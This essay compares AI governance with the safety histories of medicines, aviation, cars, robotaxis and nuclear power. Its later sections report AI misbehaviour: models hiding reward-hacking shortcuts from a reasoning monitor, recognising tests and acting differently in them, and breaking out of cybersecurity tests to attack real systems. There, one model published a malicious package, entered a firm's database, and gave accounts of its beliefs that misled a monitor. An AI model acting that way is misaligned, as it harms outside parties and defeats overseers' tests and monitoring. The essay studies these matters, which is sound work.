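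In October 1962 Congress required companies to show through well-controlled studies that a new drug works. It also abolished a rule that let a drug go on sale if the FDA failed to object in time. Senator Estes Kefauver had been working on drug legislation for years, mainly because he thought prices were too high. The thalidomide disaster gave his stalled bill the support it needed, even though thalidomide was effective as a sedative. Public alarm can produce a useful law even if the law doesn't closely match the disaster that caused the alarm.

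The FDA approved thalidomide in 1998 for a complication of leprosy, with strict precautions against its use in pregnancy. Researchers did not identify the main protein through which it causes birth defects until 2010. By then doctors had been using it safely for years, because they knew it harmed fetuses and could keep it away from pregnant women.

### Why testing from outside works for drugs

Every tablet of an approved drug contains the same molecule that patients took in the trial, and a company that changes the molecule needs a new approval. AI developers, by contrast, replace their models every few months, and customers add their own instructions, data and tools, so test results for one version may be little help in predicting how the next will behave.

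Trials also depend on patients being similar. A trial with 3,000 patients can predict what will happen to a million others because human bodies work in much the same way. This condition failed with thalidomide, because tests on adults did not predict its effect on embryos. For a general-purpose AI model, the equivalent of a patient is a situation in which someone uses it, and these situations vary far more than human bodies do. A program that only reads brain scans is closer to a drug because its uses vary less.

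Even a good trial misses rare side effects. If a drug kills one patient in 10,000, a trial with 3,000 patients has only about a 26% chance of including at least one such death. After a million people have taken the drug, about 100 will have died, and with luck doctors will notice and regulators will withdraw it. This is a terrible way to discover a side effect, but the harm is mostly limited to people who took the drug and stops growing when they stop taking it. An AI agent can harm people who never agreed to its use, as in the attack on Hugging Face, and it might be impossible to withdraw a system that had escaped human control.

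Antibiotics are a partial exception, because bacteria that become resistant in one patient can infect others. Resistance also weakened the result of the streptomycin trial. After five years, 32 of the 55 patients who had received the drug were dead, compared with 35 of the other 52, so most of its early advantage had disappeared. Hackers pose a similar problem for AI testers, because they keep looking for new ways around a model's safeguards after the tests are over.

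Finally, a drug cannot recognise a trial and behave differently in it. A company may hide bad results, and patients may feel better just because they know they are getting a new treatment, so researchers often keep both patients and doctors from knowing who gets the real drug. Some AI models, however, can recognise tests. If a model always did so and behaved well in them, running more tests would reveal nothing further about its behaviour elsewhere. Testers would have to make the tests indistinguishable from real use or find some way to inspect the model itself.

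### Whether ignorance of how AI works is without precedent

Surgeons used ether and steamboat owners used high-pressure boilers without understanding them. Gregori-Puigjané and colleagues note that at least half of all drugs date from before researchers could routinely study drugs' effects on individual molecules. Amodei was therefore wrong, taken literally, when he called the lack of understanding of AI essentially unprecedented in the history of technology in his 2025 essay on interpretability.

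The claim that AI is different is more convincing if it is about what people fail to understand. A chemist can draw every atom of metformin, but how it affects the human body, which nobody designed, remains unclear. Boilermakers knew every plate and rivet of a boiler, but not why it burst. Developers of a frontier model build the whole model and still can't say what most of its parts do. Ordinary software had already moved partly in this direction. Leveson wrote in 2004 that some systems were so complex that only a few experts could understand how they operated, and that sometimes even those experts didn't understand them completely. But programmers had written the instructions in those systems.

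An AI model is easier to experiment on than a patient taking a drug. Researchers can read every weight in the model, change one part, run it again and repeat the experiment thousands of times. They may therefore come to understand AI faster than they have come to understand medicines, unless models become more complex faster than the methods for studying them improve.

The number of AI systems in use may cause more trouble than the opacity of any one of them. Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, uses the term "intellectual debt" for relying on things that work without knowing why, and his examples include some approved drugs. *We're Not Done Yet*, a guide to AI failures from the American research organisation MITRE, summarises his concern that people may be able to isolate and limit the harm from a single unexplained system, but nobody can run all the necessary tests as systems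 multiply and interact. Ten systems form 45 pairs and a thousand form almost 500,000, not counting larger groups. Doctors have the same problem with patients who take many drugs at once, but they can usually stop one drug and see whether the patient improves.

The precedents also offer limited comfort because people had time to learn from their mistakes. The first deadly explosion on an American steamboat happened in 1816, 36 years before Congress passed a law that worked. More than 2,500 people died in the meantime, but no single explosion killed more than a few hundred, and people could build better boilers afterward.

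## Airliners, cars and nuclear power: when safety was demanded

Airline passengers are no better at judging an aircraft's safety than steamboat passengers were at judging a boiler's, yet in rich countries flying is now much safer per mile than driving. Cars have become far safer since the 1960s, as have American nuclear plants since 1979. Customers paid for most of these improvements through fares and prices, but they seldom caused them by refusing to buy.

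### What a crash costs an airline

An airline would have a strong financial reason to prevent crashes if passengers avoided it after one. Insurance covers most of the direct costs of a crash, but not the revenue lost when passengers go elsewhere. In *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988) tested whether crashes reduce demand for an airline's flights. They found little or no effect until 1978, while the US government still controlled fares and routes. After deregulation, they found weak evidence of a drop in demand, which would have lost an average jet airline about 15% of one month's revenue, or roughly $40 million.

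Borenstein and Zimmerman found that shareholders lost an average of $4.5 million per crash, which was statistically significant but very small compared with the harm to society. If a crash kills 100 people and each life is valued at only $1 million, the deaths alone cost more than twenty times the shareholders' loss. Scheraga and Ornstein, in *Market forces and airline safety*, found larger movements in share prices, but attributed them to short-term trading and concluded that these movements gave airlines no direct reason to become safer.

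The passengers' weak reaction is understandable, because they can learn little about an airline from a single crash. Suppose one airline has a fatal crash every two million flights and another every four million. The first is twice as dangerous, but someone who flies 20 times a year would never notice. The economist Ian Savage calls safety arguably the most important quality of air travel, yet observes that airlines rarely compete on it openly. An airline that advertised its low number of crashes would also remind customers of the danger.

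### Certification and accident investigation

Passengers can't check for themselves that an aircraft is safe, so regulators do much of the checking for them. Before an airline can use a new type of aircraft, the manufacturer has to show a regulator, such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States, that the design meets detailed rules. A failure that would destroy the aircraft must be expected less than once in a billion flight hours. That is more than 100,000 years of continuous flight, too long to test directly, so engineers calculate the likelihood from the failure rates of individual parts, which they can measure.

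When an aircraft crashes, investigators look for the cause, and other airlines and manufacturers can learn from the findings. In 1954 two Comets, the first model of jet airliner, broke up over the Mediterranean within three months, and Britain withdrew the model's certificate. Investigators put a Comet's cabin in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure to simulate thousands of flights, until the metal tore from fatigue. Manufacturers then knew what to strengthen. An improved Comet returned in 1958, but by then Boeing had a larger jet, which took most of the market.

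### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX passed certification and entered service in 2017. Two of the planes crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. A new program called MCAS was supposed to push the plane's nose down when the nose was too high relative to the airflow. On each flight, a single faulty sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly, and the crew could not regain control.

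Boeing had left MCAS out of the crew manuals and tried to persuade regulators not to require expensive simulator training, according to Fox Business' *US House report blasts failures of Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX certification*. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed that training. The airline's wish to avoid the cost of training worked against safety, and the airline could not see what Boeing had left out.

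The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) blamed the 737 MAX crashes on faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness among its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. Boeing was rushing to compete with Airbus's new A320neo. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* explains that Boeing's own employees did some of the certification work for the FAA. FAA managers overruled their technical experts at Boeing's request, according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020).

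After the first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its service life if nobody fixed the problem. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. China grounded the MAX the day after the second crash, and the United States did so two days later, after most other countries.

Levin (2020), in *Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes, House report says*, puts Boeing's losses in the billions of dollars. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that part of this was compensation to airlines for aircraft they couldn't use. The penalty was far larger than those Borenstein and Zimmerman had measured, partly because regulators had refused to let the aircraft fly. The Cato Institute also warns that excessive regulation could raise fares and lead more people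 to drive, which is more dangerous than flying.

The committee also criticised Boeing for keeping crucial information from airlines and the FAA as well as pilots, according to KSL's *US House report*. But MCAS, unlike a neural network, followed rules that Boeing's engineers had written and could correct. Investigators could also see from the flight recorders what it had done, so the FAA could require specific repairs, including that MCAS use two sensors instead of one.

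### Ford's safety campaign of 1956

Car makers long believed that safety doesn't sell, and their main evidence was Ford's experience in 1956. That year's Fords had stronger door latches and a steering wheel designed to give way in a crash, and customers could order seat belts and a padded dashboard. Ford devoted a third of its $21.8 million advertising budget to safety. But Chevrolet pulled ahead during the winter, and Ford went back to advertising style and performance. *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*, The Henry Ford museum's note on one of the advertisements, says that promoting safety did not increase sales.

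In *Seat Belts*, a study for the US Department of Transportation, Ronan (1979) disputes that Ford's 1956 safety campaign failed. Ford sold 25.5% fewer cars in 1956 than in 1955, but sales across the industry fell by 26.6%. Ford's market share rose slightly, from 27.6% to 28.4%, although Chevrolet had restyled its cars that year and Ford hardly had. One in seven Ford buyers ordered seat belts, and 45% ordered the padding. By comparison, only 4% had ordered power steering in its first year. Suppliers who had been making 50 belt buckles a month had to make 1,000 a day.

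Ronan also repeats Ralph Nader's account that executives at General Motors (GM), which owned Chevrolet, pressed Ford to end the campaign because talk of accidents would put people off cars in general. According to the University of Illinois Archives' *The Greatest Show of Love* (2022), Ford scrapped the safety package the following year, but Ronan writes that Ford kept it and added nothing new.

These figures are evidence against the claim that safety drove customers away, though they don't prove that it won Ford any, because nobody knows how many cars Ford would have sold with a different campaign. Demand for belts was also limited, since six out of seven buyers did without them.

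Many buyers believed that they would be better off if a crash threw them out of the car, though researchers at Cornell University had found that this more than doubled the risk of significant injury. Those who wanted seat belts couldn't tell good ones from bad. In 1956 the testing organisation Consumers Union tried 39 brands, and two-thirds failed to meet minimum standards, including belts that Chevrolet offered as optional equipment.

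### The law of 1966 and published crash tests

In 1966 Congress stopped leaving car safety to buyers and let the federal government set safety standards for every new car. Ralph Nader had published *Unsafe at Any Speed* the year before, and GM had been forced to apologise for hiring detectives to investigate him. Both houses passed their bills unanimously, and from 1968 manufacturers had to install seat belts.

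In the early 1980s only about one American driver in seven wore a seat belt, and belt use rose sharply only after states began to require it in 1984. Ronan's estimate that Ford's retreat caused 200,000 deaths over ten years is much too high because it assumes that everyone would have worn a belt. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that the new standards hadn't reduced deaths, since drivers who felt safer drove more dangerously, but most later research found a large benefit. Charles Kahane of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that enforces the standards, estimated in 2015 that vehicle safety technology had saved about 613,000 American lives since 1960, more than half of them through seat belts.

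In 1979 the agency began crashing new cars into a wall at 35 miles per hour and publishing the results, which let buyers compare the crash safety of different models for the first time. A European programme followed in 1997. It gave the Rover 100, a small British car, one star out of four for protecting its occupants, and Rover stopped making the car before the end of the year. A Volvo earned four stars within months, although manufacturers had complained that no car could.

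Crash tests created a demand for safety that had hardly existed before, because buyers no longer had to take the manufacturer's word. But they gave manufacturers a reason to improve only what was measured. In 2012 an American institute funded by insurers introduced a test in which only the front corner of the car hits an obstacle. The first eleven models tested were all from luxury brands, and cars of this kind had done well in the older tests, but only three passed. Manufacturers then strengthened that corner too. There is still no comparable test for frontier AI.

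### Cruise and the pedestrian under the car

Robotaxis are probably the closest existing example of opaque AI that the public can see in use and a regulator can forbid. They rely heavily on neural networks. In California, companies need one permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles to test them with a human driver, another to test them without one, and a third to deploy them. According to the California State Assembly, 36 companies hold permits for the first stage, but only six have ever received one for the second and three for driverless deployment.

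On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a car operated by Cruise, which was mostly owned by GM. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. Its sensors failed to detect her underneath, so it pulled over to the side of the road, dragging her more than 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its written report to NHTSA, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California. The company later agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

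Three weeks after the crash, the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives two main grounds: the cars were not safe for the public, and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV didn't have to explain the neural network to reach either conclusion, but it did need to know what the car had done, which a video showed.

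GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024, after investing more than $10 billion in it (CarSifu, *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business*, 2024). GM (2024) blamed the time and money it would take to expand and the growing competition, not the crash. But losing the permits had hurt Cruise far more than a $500,000 fine did, because it set the company back more than a year in its home market while Waymo, its main competitor, kept expanding.

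### Waymo's accident figures

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo publishes how often they crash, regardless of who was at fault, and compares this with human drivers in the same areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
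| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports NHTSA requires, and human drivers' crashes from police records. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes, because about 32% of them are never reported to the police. Without this adjustment the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. Waymo makes no such adjustment for serious injuries.

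Waymo has an interest in the result, but it has published its method in peer-reviewed journals and releases the data so that others can check its work. The human benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars, which makes it easier to beat. But in a separate study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than human drivers in recent-model cars.

These figures don't yet show whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people. At the American average of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, we would expect only about three deaths over this distance. Even no deaths would be statistically compatible with a true rate of 1.1. The figures also cover only surface streets, not freeways.

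On 11 November 2026 the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). Three of the cars had driven into a closed construction zone on 5 November, and the next day another had tried to get past police vehicles that were slowing traffic. Nobody was hurt in either incident. Waymo also suspended its freeway service in other states.

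California's DMV blocked Waymo's robotaxis from freeways partly because an earlier repair had failed. Waymo had recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June for the same kind of fault, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. NHTSA is investigating whether another repair also failed. Waymo updated its software in late 2025 to stop its cars from passing school buses with flashing lights, but most of the known violations happened after the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo says it has had no citations for this since March 2026.

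People can contribute to such failures. In January a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether the bus's signals were on. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

Robotaxis suggest that a regulator can control an opaque system quite well from outside if it can see the failures, collect reports and restrict one use at a time. Waymo can still carry passengers on city streets, where its record is good. A repair that seems to work may fail in the next construction zone, but the regulator could find that out in this case because the zone was on a public road, whereas few outsiders can watch an AI agent at work inside its developer's network.

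### American nuclear operators inspect one another

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators thought it had closed. They reduced the emergency cooling, and about half of the reactor's core melted. Little radiation escaped, and researchers have found no clear effect on people's health. A similar valve had stuck open at a plant in Ohio 18 months earlier, but nobody had passed on a clear warning.

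Before the end of the year, American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its teams, which include staff from other companies, inspect each plant about every two years and grade it. The grades aren't public, but the heads of the companies learn one another's, and the industry's mutual insurer considers them when it sets premiums. In 1987 the government closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after operators slept on duty. The Institute told the owner's board that management was to blame, and the company's two top executives soon left.

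Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) explains why competitors would do this. After Three Mile Island, every operator believed that one more serious accident anywhere could close all their plants. Federal law also requires every operator to contribute if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, currently up to about $160 million per reactor.

Safer plants were also more profitable, because they had fewer unplanned shutdowns. American reactors produced about 56% of their maximum output in 1980 and have produced around 90% since the early 2000s. Better maintenance and management probably explain much of the improvement in both safety and output, so it is hard to say how much the inspections achieved on their own.

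As with nuclear operators, a disaster caused by one AI developer could lead governments to restrict them all. But most American nuclear operators had regional monopolies when they founded the Institute, so they lost no customers by sharing what they knew. They also had a regulator that could shut them down if the inspections failed. AI developers compete for the same customers, and the dispute over embedded evaluators shows that they guard their secrets even from inspectors they have invited.

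### Countries that gave up nuclear power

Some countries rejected nuclear power altogether. In November 1978, before any of the famous accidents, Austrians voted by 50.5% to 49.5% not to switch on a plant they had already built. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, a year after the Chernobyl disaster in the Soviet Union, and Italy had closed its last reactors by 1990. Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors in 2011, after the accident at Fukushima in Japan, and the last three in April 2023. France, which had little coal or gas of its own, continued to get most of its electricity from nuclear plants.

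These decisions did not follow the measured risk. Our World in Data estimates that coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution, and nuclear power about 0.03, even counting Chernobyl and Fukushima. Germany replaced much of its lost nuclear output by burning more coal and gas. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that the resulting pollution killed about 1,100 people a year.

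The psychologist Paul Slovic reported in *Perception of Risk* (1987) that members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, ranked nuclear power as the most dangerous of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it twentieth. Experts mostly judged risk by expected deaths per year, while other people gave more weight to whether a danger was unfamiliar, involuntary and potentially catastrophic. Coal kills people one at a time rather than in a single disaster, and the deaths can seldom be traced to a particular power station.

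People who feared nuclear power had some good reasons. Past death rates are a poor guide to the risk of an accident worse than any so far, and they leave out radioactive waste and the towns around Chernobyl and Fukushima that people had to abandon. But refusing one technology means using another, and voters paid much less attention to the dangers of coal.

This history gives some support to Aschenbrenner's argument that society will block an AI system it believes to be dangerous. AI has several of the features that make people dread nuclear power. But countries refused nuclear power partly because it was easy to refuse. A reactor takes years to build, cannot be copied or moved, and has substitutes. Italy could buy electricity from France, and no neighbour could use its own power stations to gain a military advantage over Italy. A government that refuses advanced AI may fear that other countries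 will use the technology to gain such an advantage.

### How the technologies compare

Making a technology safe took more than customers who bore the harm themselves. Airline passengers bore the harm of crashes but hardly reacted to them, and the people most at risk from a nuclear plant were often not the ones choosing its electricity. Safety improved most where outsiders could see a failure and trace it to a cause, and where some authority could then require a repair. Frontier AI only partly meets these conditions, and rivalry between states gives governments another reason not to insist on them.

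| Technology | Is failure visible? | Can people trace it to a cause? | Does the buyer bear the harm? | Is it small enough to learn from? | Does rivalry between states push use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam boilers | Yes | Poorly at first, later well | Partly, with crews and bystanders | Yes | Little |
| Medicines | Often only in a trial | Usually to the drug, not always to the mechanism | Mostly | Usually | Little |
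| Airliners | Yes | Usually | Yes, as passengers | Yes | Some |
| Cars | Yes | Usually | Partly, with other road users | Yes | Little |
| Robotaxis | Yes, on public roads | To an event, less reliably to a fault in the network | Partly, with other road users | Yes | Some |
| Nuclear power | Accidents yes, radiation's effects often not | Usually | Little more than other people nearby | Small faults yes, a meltdown barely | Some, mainly in the Cold War |
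| Frontier AI | Everyday faults yes, hidden tendencies no | Often only to what the system did | Partly, and sometimes not at all | So far, but perhaps not always | Strongly |

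## Whether meeting the demand makes a system safe

In 2023 a reader of Aschenbrenner's essay replied that commerce rewards a system that appears to do what its users want, which is easier to build than one that really does and keeps doing so as it becomes more powerful. The reader expected companies to work hard to avoid another public failure like Bing's chatbot, but to neglect hidden tendencies to deceive. Developers might even fool themselves, because the methods that make a model fit to sell also make it look safe.

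Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, gives an example of a system that satisfied its evaluators without doing its task. OpenAI used human feedback to train a simulated robot to grasp an object. The robot learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, which looked like grasping to the people judging it. A second camera would have shown that it wasn't grasping the object, but developers can only add checks for faults they have thought of.

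### Problems that leaders can recognise

Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it. They are unlikely to allow a system to be deployed if they know such a problem is unsolved. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so they may well allow deployment without a solution. Dai grants that most problems lie in between.

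Given this distinction, Dai thinks work on legible problems can do more harm than good. Suppose a company won't release a model until it stops inventing facts, which will take three years. The model also has a hidden tendency to deceive that would take five years to fix, and the company's leaders don't know about it. If extra researchers solve the first problem in one year, the company releases the model two years earlier, and those working on deception have two fewer years before release. Dai therefore also thinks that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

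Dai also restates Paul Christiano's counterargument that researchers may have to solve the legible problems first to learn how to solve the illegible ones. One commenter on the post worried that fixing legible problems often makes the illegible ones worse. The commenter's main example was training models on human ratings, the method that produced the robot's trick.

Other commenters doubted that leaders would hold back a system even when they understood its problems. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Another thought people can be amazingly good at overlooking obvious problems when they have the right incentives. Customers also kept paying for coding models that openly cheated, which supports this objection. If the commenters are right, helping leaders understand a problem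 is much less useful than solving it, though it is still hard to see how leaders could refuse a system over a problem they had never heard of.

Some problems may stay illegible for a long time. Dai's *Problems I've tried to legibilize* (2025) includes people's tendency to neglect risks while trying to do good, and the possibility that AI systems need to be good at philosophy before anyone can rely on them for safety research. Customers are unlikely to test for either. Dai felt some hopelessness about explaining the whole list to the people who matter.

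### A penalty on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this text for signs of misbehaviour. In October 2026 Google described a training run that had accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the reasoning as well (Dragan and Popa 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Shortcuts here are ways of earning the reward without doing the task properly, such as writing code that passes the tests but doesn't work.

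Over the run with the penalty, words associated with shortcuts became 61% rarer in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common, according to a passage of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If those signs are a good guide to the number of shortcuts, every 1,000 shortcuts at the start became 1,260 by the end, and the number that went unmentioned rose from 112 to about 459.

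In a comparable run where the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This suggests that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run. Google studied only one small run, which was not part of any model it sells, so the size of the effect may differ in other models. But a customer or regulator who insisted that a model's reasoning never mention cheating could push developers towards the same result.

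Google says it avoids training its models against its monitors, to keep the models' reasoning informative, and urges other developers to do the same (Mowshowitz, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). Shah and Farquhar (2026) explain in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* why Google DeepMind's safety team thinks the reasoning can stay informative. On easy tasks, a model's stated reasoning often differs from its real reasoning because it doesn't need to write anything down to get the answer. On hard tasks, it needs the text to work out the answer, so the text has to contain much of the real reasoning. The team's experiments supported this. Mowshowitz also notes that Argon can often evade monitoring of its reasoning, but does worse on hard tasks when it does so.

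### Models that recognise tests

Even very simple programs can come to behave differently in a test. Korzekwa cites an experiment in which Charles Ofria let self-copying computer programs evolve through random mutations but tried to keep their copying speed from increasing. After each mutation, Ofria measured the new program's speed in a separate test environment and deleted the program if it was faster than its parent. Speeds stayed level for a while, then rose. The programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received the test's inputs.

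If a frontier model can tell when it is being tested, its developer's test results can be badly misleading. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it thinks are real and never when it thinks it is being tested. If it recognises 90% of tests, it will misbehave in only 1% of tests but in 10% of real use.

Mowshowitz reports that Gemini 4 Argon recognises tests much more often than earlier Gemini models, and that the evidence on how much this affects its behaviour is mixed. In one case, Argon decided against hijacking a compiler (a program that turns code into software) after reasoning that if it did, "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". A tester who looked only at its actions would have recorded a pass, but the reason it gave would not apply where its behaviour was unlikely to end up in a paper.

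Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. Shah and Farquhar describe tests in which Gemini misbehaved because it treated them as tests of strategic skill. When Anthropic simulated a hacking exercise, Claude Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity or breaking into an outside system, in 82% of runs. In all of those runs, it had correctly described the situation as fake in some way. The test may therefore have exaggerated the danger, but a model that treats any action as permitted in a situation it considers fake is dangerous if it often mistakes real situations for fake ones.

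One remedy is to build tests from real situations a model has encountered in use. Shah and Farquhar's team does this, but doubts these tests would catch a very competent deceiver. They may catch less competent ones, which fits Shah's long-standing expectation that deception will become visible early.

### Two reasons to doubt the product safety model

Many proposals for governing AI treat it like other products. A developer builds a system, someone checks it, and it either goes into use or back to the developer for more work. Korzekwa gives two reasons why this is not enough for advanced AI, but accepts that such checks may help as part of a larger set of rules.

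First, nobody can yet check a finished system reliably. It may have learned something that works in training but fails elsewhere, its solutions may be too complicated for people to judge, and it has a reason to hide its goals if they conflict with people's. Some of these problems appeared even in the robot and Ofria's programs, which had very limited abilities.

Korzekwa's second reason is that an AI system can do harm before anyone releases it. A faulty brake line endangers the public only once the car is on the road, whereas an AI system in development may escape through an internet connection or by manipulating the people who work on it. Escaping may not take much intelligence. In 1988 the Morris worm, a program with no ability to plan, spread within 24 hours to an estimated 6,000 of the 60,000 computers then on the internet.

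### Break-ins during tests

The second reason was mostly theoretical in 2023. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment. Nine days later, on 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reported three cases, found in a search of Anthropic's own records, in which Claude models had entered outside organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic found a fourth case in August.

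In each test, a model had to break into a target machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve a secret. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. The runs lasted 10 to 34 hours, and the models lacked the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic adds to the versions it sells.

Claude Mythos 5's behavior worried Anthropic most. It read that someone at the fictional company regularly installed a software package whose name nobody had yet registered on PyPI, the public site that supplies most Python software. It published a malicious package there under that name. To get the email address it needed for an account, it first looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, then found a free email service. Fifteen outside systems, probably all belonging to security firms that scan new software, installed the package. One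 of them leaked its passwords, which Mythos 5 used to enter the firm's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, copied user data in bulk and deleted records. An unreleased research model lost its target when the target machine shut down on schedule. It went looking for the machine, broke into somebody else's system, and stopped when it recognised the name of a real company. Stopping may have been luck, because when researchers replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. The fourth case, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, happened in January, so it had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

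These incidents confirm that a system can harm outsiders before its release, and the harm came from tests that were supposed to protect the public. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that one testing company, Irregular, was involved in incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic believes that properly isolated environments would have prevented its own incidents. But OpenAI's models got out of an environment that was meant to be isolated, so correct settings may not always be enough.

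The evidence is weaker for another part of Korzekwa's argument, that advanced AI is likely to seek influence beyond its task. Anthropic found that its models kept trying to solve the exercise throughout and did not try to hide what they had done. They recklessly pursued a goal that people had given them. That distinction mattered little to the firm whose database Mythos 5 entered, but a model that sought influence for its own sake would be much harder to stop.

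### What Mythos 5 wrote about the internet

In July, Anthropic said that its models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed everything was simulated. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. By September, Anthropic regretted making such strong claims about the model's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

Several experiments had undermined the explanation. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of information the model had received, without the rest of the record, and the copies judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment for only about 1%. They also replayed the moment before the model committed to the malicious package. When given stronger evidence that the internet was real, the model wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of replays,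 up from about 11%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time either way. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package as planned.

None of this proves that Mythos 5 was lying. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, and compares its behaviour to biased reasoning. But its answers depended partly on who was supposed to read them. The model admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers when researchers told it that the operators would not see them, and in 13% otherwise.

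The case also shows a limit to Shah and Farquhar's argument about hard tasks. Mythos 5 needed written reasoning to plan the attack, and anyone could read the plan. But it could plan the attack without stating accurately whether the internet was real, and its inaccurate account misled a monitor. An AI system that Anthropic uses to review such records flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the reasoning and about 50% when it could not. The unreleased research model's reasoning, by contrast, helped the monitor, which would probably have missed the break-in if the model had not written about the harm.

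A buyer who tested obedience by giving an instruction and immediately checking whether the model followed it would also have been misled, because the model would have looked much more obedient than it was. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 to leave other systems alone, it stopped at once in 90% of replays. When they gave the reminder three steps earlier, it stopped in only 40%.

### The version that employees preferred

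Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5. It trained one partly on tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, and rewarded the model only if it accepted failure instead of trying to get around the obstacle. It left these tasks out of the other version's training, partly because weak evidence suggested that they made models lazy. It also penalised that version for asking unnecessary questions.

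The second version did slightly worse in alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Anthropic chose it because employees found it much more usable and the company concluded that customers would probably prefer it too. Anthropic now thinks that leaving out the tasks was a mistake and probably helped make Mythos 5 unusually misaligned. It had relied on what users seemed to like when its tests showed no clear reason not to, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o.

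Later work suggests that the repair would have been real. Anthropic gave a half-trained copy of Mythos 5 a wider range of such tasks. Its average score for biased reasoning in simulated situations was about 2.8 on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Newer models also score better, even though Anthropic wasn't tracking this fault closely when it trained most of them, so developers can sometimes fix faults they aren't measuring closely. But the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 still did something severely harmful in about 30% of the simulated hacking exercises, and nobody knows how well these simulations predict real-world behaviour.

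### Use inside the company

A developer can keep using a model that it considers too dangerous to sell. When Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026, it gave access only to selected cybersecurity partners, because the model was so good at finding software flaws. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* reports that Google's engineers were already using it every day to debug programs, move large bodies of code and design algorithms. Google also planned to give its internal teams a version without the safeguards against hacking, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet's most advanced model yet*.

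This is reasonable, because Google can identify its engineers more easily than its customers, and the engineers need the model's full abilities to repair software. But limiting who can use a model mainly protects people against misuse. It protects them much less against the trouble that Shah thinks a misaligned model could cause inside the company that built it, and customers have no say in how the company uses the model internally.

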